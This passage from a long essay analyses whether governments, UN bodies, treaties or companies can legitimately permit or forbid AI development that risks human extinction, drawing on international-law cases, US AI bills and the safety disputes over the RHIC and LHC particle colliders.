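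According to the judges, a state can break its duty even if no harm follows, and an injured state has to prove a causal link only when it claims reparation. This suits extinction risk, since any complaint would have to come before the harm. The judges added that duties to protect the climate are owed to all states, so even an uninjured state may demand that another stop breaking them. If the same were true of AI, Kenya could object without showing that it was in more danger than anyone else.

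Kenya would still need somewhere to bring its complaint. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept the court's general jurisdiction either, so Kenya would need to find a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction over the dispute.

### The fallout cases

Governments have exposed the whole world to danger before. From the 1940s, several tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the wind carried radioactive fallout across borders.

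The American chemist Linus Pauling and others, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, sued the US secretary of defense and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958 to stop American nuclear tests. They claimed that the fallout would injure them and later generations, and the officials had no lawful authority to spread it. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the tests were lawful. One reason was that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue, because people in general faced the same injury they feared. The trial judge also held that the United Nations Charter gave individuals no rights they could enforce in an American court. Pauling sued again, and in 1964 an appeals court ruled that judges should not decide such large questions of national policy.

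A family can sue a factory that poisons its well, but American courts dismissed Linus Pauling's suit to stop nuclear tests because the danger he alleged threatened everybody. The same reasoning would make extinction risk one of the hardest risks to challenge in an American court.

States can bring claims that individuals can't. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific from 1966, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice. Australia claimed that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation. France replied that the amount reaching Australia was too small to endanger anyone's health.

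Australia thus claimed a right to refuse even a small exposure, whereas France thought the answer depended on the size of the danger. The judges never ruled on which position was right. In June 1973 they ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, refused to appear and kept testing. In 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground. That December the judges ruled, by nine votes to six, that the announcement was legally binding and that there was nothing left to decide.

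The two countries got most of what they wanted, but the court never ruled that they were entitled to it, so the case is weak authority for a right to refuse risks imposed from abroad. The interim order is more encouraging, because the judges were willing to protect the two countries before anyone had proved harm. But France's response shows that such an order can do little against a government determined to continue.

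### Survival and the unborn

In 1996 the ICJ gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The court acknowledged that these weapons could destroy all civilization and harm future generations. It said the environment represents the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn", and confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

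The judges held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but they could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the court's president broke the tie.

The opinion gives little support to a government that defends a dangerous AI project as necessary for national survival. The judges were considering a state under attack, and they left open whether even that state could lawfully use weapons that could destroy civilization. The opinion also gives little support to critics of AI developers. If the judges would not rule out every use of such weapons, international law probably contains no general ban on risking civilization's destruction.

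### What current laws and bills require

International law may expect a state to license dangerous activities, but American law doesn't yet do so for AI. California, New York and Illinois have the most important statutes on frontier developers, and none requires a developer to get permission for the risk. New York came closest when its legislature passed an earlier version that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that prohibition.

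A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would go further and fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to the text on congress.wiki. In October 2026 Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

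Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

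| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Who decides whether a model goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
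| S. 2938 | Proposed | Federal evaluation | The developer, if it complies with the evaluation programme |
| Anthropic's draft | Proposed | Outside evaluation | The developer, unless a court blocks the model |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Proposed | Ban on superintelligence, safety rules for other advanced AI | A federal department |

Anthropic's draft and the Sanders-Casar bill differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft lets a developer release a model unless the government can show that it is dangerous, while the Sanders-Casar bill keeps the model off the market unless the developer can satisfy the department. The bill is closer to the Commission's requirement of prior permission. Casar argued that letting companies set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

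His bill may cover some current models, because the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than greatly outperforming everyone at nearly everything. The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although 68% of likely voters supported the proposal in a poll covered by Common Dreams.

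Those were all American voters. Sanders said when he announced the bill that the American people "and people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but his bill would give foreigners no say in what the department approves. This matters less for the ban, which is meant to protect foreigners too, than for the approvals, where an American official would decide what level of danger was acceptable for Kenyans.

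Legislators outside the United States can raise the subject, as members of Britain's House of Lords did in a debate in early 2026, but they can't regulate a training run in California.

### If Washington and Beijing agreed

The Sanders-Casar bill would also require the American government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. They mostly have China in mind.

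The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but neither government has announced a limit on the risk that developers may take. Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and Axios reported that the United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should stay "always under human control".

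A firm agreement to stop would benefit everyone, and the history of nuclear testing suggests that a few powerful states can achieve a lot. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end their tests in the atmosphere, which they could do without other countries' permission. Most other countries later joined the treaty, but France and China didn't and kept testing, which led Australia and New Zealand to sue France in 1973.

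Suppose the US and Chinese governments agreed that a 1% risk of extinction from advanced AI was acceptable and decided to go ahead. Together they govern a little over a fifth of humanity, and the Chinese public can't vote its government out. Their agreement would not reduce the risk to the other six billion or so people.

Treaty law likewise prevents two states from imposing obligations on a third without its consent, so they couldn't sign away Kenya's right to object. The Security Council can bind states that didn't agree to a particular decision, but the United States and China hold only two of its fifteen seats.

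## Whether United Nations bodies could permit or forbid the risk

The United Nations has 193 member states, so its bodies can claim to represent far more people than the US and Chinese governments do together. But a body can have the legal power to make a decision without the legitimacy to make it for everyone. It can also have the power to forbid a danger without the power to let one party endanger the lives of others.

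### What the Security Council could forbid

The Security Council is the only United Nations body that can give orders to governments in general. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, except on procedural matters.

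Under the Charter, the United Nations' founding treaty, the Council could ban superintelligence worldwide roughly like this:

1. Under Article 39, it finds that the development of superintelligence is a threat to the peace.
2. Under Article 41, which covers measures short of force, it orders every state to prohibit such development on its territory.
3. Under Article 25, all member states have to comply, including those that opposed the ban.
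4. Each government passes a law against it, because the Council's orders bind states and not companies.
5. If a government refuses, the Council can impose sanctions and, under Article 42, authorize force.

The threat need not be military. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. But members don't always agree on what counts as a threat. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security matter, although twelve of the fifteen members voted for it.

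For most of its history, the Security Council dealt with particular conflicts. It began making general law in September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when Resolution 1373 ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then, so the Council was imposing duties that most states had not formally accepted. The resolution also created the Council's counter-terrorism machinery, which was still operating 25 years later, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

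Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, is a closer model for AI. It requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Some governments complained that fifteen states were legislating for the whole world, but the Council adopted it unanimously, as it had Resolution 1373. No permanent member wanted to protect terrorists, and all five kept their own nuclear weapons. But a ban on superintelligence would restrict companies that the United States and China want to succeed, and either government could veto it.

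The United States would probably oppose a UN ban on the most advanced AI work. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he said much the same at a summit in New Delhi five months later. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes him dismissing existential risk as an "ideological fixation". China is not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but that doesn't mean it would accept a ban on its own companies' most advanced work.

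### Whether any body could permit it

No article of the United Nations Charter lets a UN body license a danger to everyone. The Security Council can authorize a war because the Charter prohibits the use of force and gives the Council power to make exceptions. The Charter does not prohibit building dangerous technology, so there is no ban to which the Council could make an exception.

The Security Council might still argue that its approval overrode a treaty forbidding the risk, because Article 103 puts states' duties under the Charter above their duties under other treaties. But the Council has to act in accordance with the United Nations' purposes, and in 1995 judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the idea that the Council's powers were unlimited. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down European rules that carried out Council sanctions, because they violated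 the fundamental rights of the people they targeted. A resolution that accepted a serious chance of killing everyone would be far easier to challenge legally than one that froze assets.

The nearest thing to a precedent is the case of the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time it governed the islands under a United Nations trusteeship. In March 1954 a test spread fallout over inhabited atolls, and the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council, which supervised such territories, declined. It recommended that the United States take precautions to keep the islanders safe if it considered more tests necessary for world peace and security. Testing continued for another four years, and the Marshallese government has since said that the United Nations authorized it.

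The Trusteeship Council had a much clearer legal responsibility for the Marshallese than any United Nations body has for humanity. Even so, it is hard to believe the Council had the right to accept the danger for people who had just asked it not to. The case also shows a risk in creating a body that can approve such dangers. A government or company that wants to go ahead can cite the body's official approval, and the people in danger may be no safer.

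### What the Assembly and the court could add

In the General Assembly, each state has one vote and none has a veto. Important questions need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly controls the UN's budget, but it can only make recommendations about what governments do at home.

Governments sometimes follow General Assembly resolutions. In 1991 the Assembly called for an end to fishing with very large driftnets on the high seas, and the main fleets largely stopped, partly because the United States threatened trade penalties. But when a divided Assembly called for a ban on human cloning in 2005, Britain said it would still allow cloning for medical research. A resolution calling for a halt to superintelligence could put pressure on governments, but an American company could lawfully ignore it.

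The International Court of Justice can advise on any legal question that the UN General Assembly or Security Council sends it. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States and China could not veto a request for an opinion on what states owe one another when a company on their territory might endanger everyone. The opinion would take time. The General Assembly requested the court's climate opinion in March 2023 and received it in July 2025. The judges could say whether existing law allows a government to let the company proceed, but they could not authorize something the law forbids.

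### The bodies the United Nations has built for AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives neither body the power to regulate. It also limits both to non-military uses of AI, although the same model can have civilian and military uses.

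The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members who serve as individuals for three years, with no more than two from any country or organization. They assess existing research and publish a yearly report that has to be "non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

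The Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On the opening day the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). The session produced an 18-page summary by its two chairs, who found delegations converging in four areas:

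- AI could help countries develop, if they weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Poorer countries lack the computing power, data and skills to benefit from AI.
- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the areas listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* concerns how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable or who may accept it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that delegations had offered very little on a forum to keep AI from threatening peace or security. It describes universal access to the technology, a recurring theme, as more promising. A world body would not necessarily be more cautious than a company, because a government whose citizens have hardly any access to advanced AI may worry more about missing out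 than about extinction.

The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and its chairs must first consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international governance.

The Security Council has gone further into the subject, but only in discussion. On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Amodei told members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to it. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both men asked for safeguards. Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe (Xinhua's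 *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Both men asked for common standards and testing, but neither asked the Council whether his company could continue its work.

Kratsios answered that the risk of losing control was no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, concluded instead that preventing disaster "cannot be left to" the companies. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures before the meeting, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

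| Body | How it decides | Power to forbid the risk | Power to permit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes, if it finds a threat to the peace | None in the Charter |
| General Assembly | One vote per state, two-thirds on important questions | Can recommend a ban | Can express approval, without legal effect |
| International Court of Justice | Majority of judges | Can advise that the law forbids it | Can advise that the law allows it |
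| AI panel | 40 experts write reports | None | None |
| Global Dialogue | Two chairs summarize the discussion | None | None |

### Whom the United Nations represents

António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in Delhi in February 2026 that AI's future "cannot be decided by a few countries" or left to "a few billionaires" (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Security Council more broadly that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The Council does badly by that standard. Its five permanent members govern about a quarter of humanity and owe their seats to the outcome of the Second World War, while India, the most populous country, must be elected to a seat. Changing this requires an amendment to the Charter, which any permanent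 member can block.

The General Assembly includes nearly every country and gives each one vote, regardless of population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority even if every state voted, though only about a tenth of the world's people live in them. Individuals have no seat in either body, and many of the governments in both have never won a free election. Women in Saudi Arabia, for example, have no more control over their country's vote at the United Nations than over OpenAI's board.

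The fifteen governments on the UN Security Council could have a reasonable claim to forbid superintelligence but hardly any claim to permit it. Rost draws on four tests that the legal theorist Mattias Kumm proposed for authority beyond the state: whether a body acts lawfully, whether a lower level of government could do the job, whether people can take part and hold the body to account, and whether it protects fundamental rights. A Council ban would do fairly well on three of them, because the Charter allows it, no single country can contain an extinction risk, and the ban would protect people's lives. It would fall short on participation. A Council decision to accept the risk would fall just as short on participation, and it would also lack a legal basis and endanger the lives it was supposed to protect.

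In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to judging AI governance only by its results. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum and that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks it. By that standard, even a wise ban from the Council would be defective, though a flawed process seems easier to forgive when governments use it to protect people than when they use it to endanger them.

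In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the international lawyer Silja Voeneky uses human rights as the standard for governing existential risks. This standard covers even people whom no government properly represents, because the right to life doesn't depend on having a vote. But human rights law doesn't forbid every activity that might kill someone, and the standard is less useful for deciding how small a risk must be before a government may allow it.

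### The comparison with a company

People who want the United Nations to decide can concede all these defects and point out that, at present, the boards of a few companies decide, and nobody in Kenya or Brazil has any formal part in the decision. Even the Security Council has elected members from Africa, Asia and Latin America, meets largely in public, and needs the votes of nine governments to act. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the organization's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, but that this also makes agreement on substance harder.

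The comparison is a good reason to let a United Nations body overrule a company that wants to go ahead, but a much weaker reason to think that the body could authorize the company. The body may have more authority than the company and still not have enough to accept the risk. An Assembly vote in favour of building superintelligence would deserve more respect than Altman's decision, but the governments casting the votes would still be accepting a risk of death for billions of people who never gave them that power.

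A more representative body could also make worse decisions. Diplomats might trade their votes on AI for help with a debt or a border dispute, and most know less about the technology than the people building it. These are reasons to give diplomats good scientific advice, which is the panel's purpose, but they don't give the companies a better claim to decide, because knowing more about a risk doesn't entitle anyone to accept it for others.

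### An agency or a treaty

Others want a new institution. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments should control AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

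The IAEA has less power than this comparison suggests. It inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. Its board has 35 member states, with some seats reserved for those most advanced in nuclear technology, and takes most decisions by simple majority. If the board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the country to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

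An AI agency built the same way would probably give the United States and China guaranteed seats. It could catch a developer breaking agreed limits, but each government would still decide whether its own companies could proceed. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reported that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy doubts governments will create such an agency, because they would struggle to control the technology's spread. His concern is reasonable for finished models, which anyone can copy, but training a new frontier model still takes huge data centres, which are much easier to find.

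Bengio asked the Council for stricter requirements, under which developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. Frontier AI would also need a licence, as medicines and aircraft do, but he did not say who should issue it.

The International Seabed Authority already issues licences on humanity's behalf. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority gives companies contracts to explore for metals. The United States never joined, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the same seabed. So states can create a licensing body for all of humanity, but a powerful country that hasn't joined can ignore it. The Authority is also a limited precedent for AI because states gave it control over minerals that no person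 or country owned, while a body that licensed AI risk would be making decisions about lives that already belong to the people living them.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a better voting rule than either of these bodies. If its members can't agree on tighter limits for a chemical, two-thirds of them can decide, if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds those who lost the vote. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. For AI, a double majority like this would prevent rich countries from accepting a risk over the objections of poor ones, though the votes would still be those of governments rather than people.

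*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track advanced chips and stop dangerous research. The limits would stay until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. The treaty would also let members act against a country trying to build superintelligence, even if it had never joined, with force as a last resort.

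A treaty prohibiting premature superintelligence needs relatively little authority, and two governments could begin by restraining their own companies. Using force is harder to justify, because bombing a data centre in a country outside the treaty would normally require the Security Council's approval unless it was a response to an armed attack. Somebody would also eventually have to decide that superintelligence was no longer premature. If the United States and China made that decision, they would be accepting the remaining risk for everyone else.

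### How long it could take

The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, suggest that agreement could come slowly. In 2013, before OpenAI existed, governments decided to discuss these weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members work by consensus, so any one of them can hold up the rest. In 2025 Guterres repeated his call for a binding ban by 2026, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. By late 2026 the governments still had no treaty and had not settled whether any rules would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

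Thirteen years is far too slow for an industry whose leading companies release new models every few months, but governments have moved faster. The Security Council took seventeen days to adopt Resolution 1373, because all its members wanted it. In 2017 most of the world's states took a few months to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 voted to adopt it. They were this quick partly because the nuclear powers stayed away, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined since. A treaty against superintelligence could pass just as fast without the United States and China, but it would leave the most advanced data centres running.

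## The safety disputes over particle colliders

Physicists have built two particle colliders that some people feared would destroy the Earth, and both projects went ahead without worldwide permission. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, belongs to the European laboratory CERN and mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. Both ran for years without a disaster. People who think AI developers need no authorization can cite them as a precedent.

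### What people feared

In July 1999 Scientific American printed a letter asking about black holes at Brookhaven. The same issue carried a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who compared a hypothetical particle called a strangelet to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Newspapers took up the story, and four physicists, including Wilczek, reviewed the danger for Brookhaven. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which a collision might end the world:

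- **Strangelets.** Ordinary matter consists mainly of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks. If it were stable and negatively charged, it could attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it, grow and repeat the process until nothing else was left.
- **Black holes.** A collision might squeeze enough energy into a tiny space to form a microscopic black hole. If the black hole didn't evaporate, it could settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.
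- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. They also calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole.

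### The cosmic-ray argument

The reviewers did not want to rely on theory alone, so they looked for places where nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the argument to CERN's machine roughly as follows:

1. To match an LHC collision, a cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts.
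2. About 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive each second.
3. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> collisions.
4. Each of the LHC's two main detectors expected about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in its working life. Nature has therefore run the whole LHC programme on the Earth about 100,000 times.
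5. The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so nature has run the programme there about a billion times.
6. The Earth and the Sun still exist, so these collisions are very unlikely to be dangerous.

The argument is especially strong against vacuum decay, because a bubble formed almost anywhere would have spread. Jaffe and colleagues cite a 1983 estimate that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, while RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. They put the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum at no more than about 2 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

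They assessed the risk from strangelets by looking at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron on its surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

This reasoning has a gap. When two cars of equal weight and speed crash head-on, the wreckage stays roughly where it is, but when a speeding car hits a parked one, the wreckage keeps moving. Collisions in a collider are like the first crash, and a cosmic ray striking the Moon is like the second. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out that a strangelet made on the Moon might move so fast that it would break apart in the rock, while a slow one made at Brookhaven could survive.

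Dar and colleagues closed the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since a few of those collisions are nearly head-on. Any slow strangelets they produced would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would eventually explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC's chance of making a dangerous strangelet was at most about 2 in a billion per year.

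### Why black holes required denser stars

The physicists' assurance about black holes lasted only until 2001, when two teams calculated that the LHC, then under construction, might make them if space has extra dimensions. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's assumptions.

CERN's first safety report on the LHC, published in 2003, stated that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Most physicists expect this, but nobody had observed it, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory raised doubts about it. CERN commissioned further work. In their 2008 review, Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate, but their safety argument no longer depended on evaporation.

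In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) supplied the missing argument by examining what a black hole would do if Hawking radiation didn't happen. The Earth or the Sun would stop an electrically charged black hole, even if a cosmic ray had produced it moving at nearly the speed of light. Many such black holes would have collected inside both bodies by now, and neither has been destroyed.

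A neutral black hole is harder to rule out. It would interact with matter only through gravity, and one made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth after hitting roughly one particle. Even the Sun isn't dense enough to stop it. But one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The survival of the Earth and the Sun therefore doesn't show that neutral black holes are safe.

Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, and to neutron stars, which are denser still. Both can stop a fast neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano then compared how quickly the black hole would grow inside the Earth and inside these stars, using the fastest plausible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars.

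How soon a black hole made in a collider could threaten the Earth depends on how many dimensions space and time have. With eight or more, it would take about 100 billion years, and the Sun will die long before that. With six, it might take only tens of thousands of years. But in every case where the Earth would be in danger soon, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

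The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this shortly before the LHC started. Johnson, a law professor, writes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all. Johnson also notes that physicists replaced one safety argument with another whenever someone found a weakness, while the conclusion never changed. In 2010 John Ellis, the CERN theorist who had worked on the 2008 review, told Physics World that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion", but added that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

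Honest scientists also fix their arguments when someone finds a flaw, and the fixes made this argument stronger. But a review is easier to trust if the reviewers could have decided that the collider should stay off.

### What a small bound means

Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that their own figures did not support this. At a risk of 2 in a billion a year, running RHIC for 500 million years would carry about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

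The mistake came from treating an upper bound as reassuring in itself. If a restaurant has served 1,000 meals without poisoning anyone, its food may be perfectly safe, but the record alone can't show that the risk is much below 1 in 1,000 per meal. Similarly, the survival of stars showed only that RHIC's risk was below a certain level, and the true risk could have been zero.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether the bounds were low enough. He multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion:

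| Source of the bound | Highest chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years | Highest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thought politicians would clearly never have approved an experiment certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that, by standard principles of risk analysis, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the 1 in 50 million bound, called it "absurd" to multiply that bound by the population.

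Kent was right to do the multiplication, because Dar and colleagues had offered the bound as sufficient proof of safety. His objection has less force against Jaffe and colleagues' final paper, which relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets could not form. But in their first version, they had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized this remark, they removed it and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the first version.

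Kent tried to work out a better limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million a year. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone should be below about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. If future generations count, the limit falls to about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits are far stricter than any the reviewers had considered. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly set the limit at three in a million before the first test, but Kent could find no calculation behind that number.

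Some physicists and officials suggested that a risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of a huge asteroid strike. Kent put the chance of such a strike causing human extinction at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million a year, but objected that one danger doesn't excuse adding another. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that many more die naturally, because its victims had "made no choice to accept the extra risk".

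Kent also asked who had decided what risk was acceptable at RHIC. Theoretical physicists and administrators had set the criteria, not the public or specialists in risk. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone built the next collider, with experts who had no stake in it taking part, though he didn't ask for a world vote.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give a tiny risk and still be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

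P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

P(*X*) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

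Serious mistakes in scientific papers are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. RHIC's experts missed a flaw in their safety argument. If collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that happened to survive could study the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, and still found a risk below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> a year.

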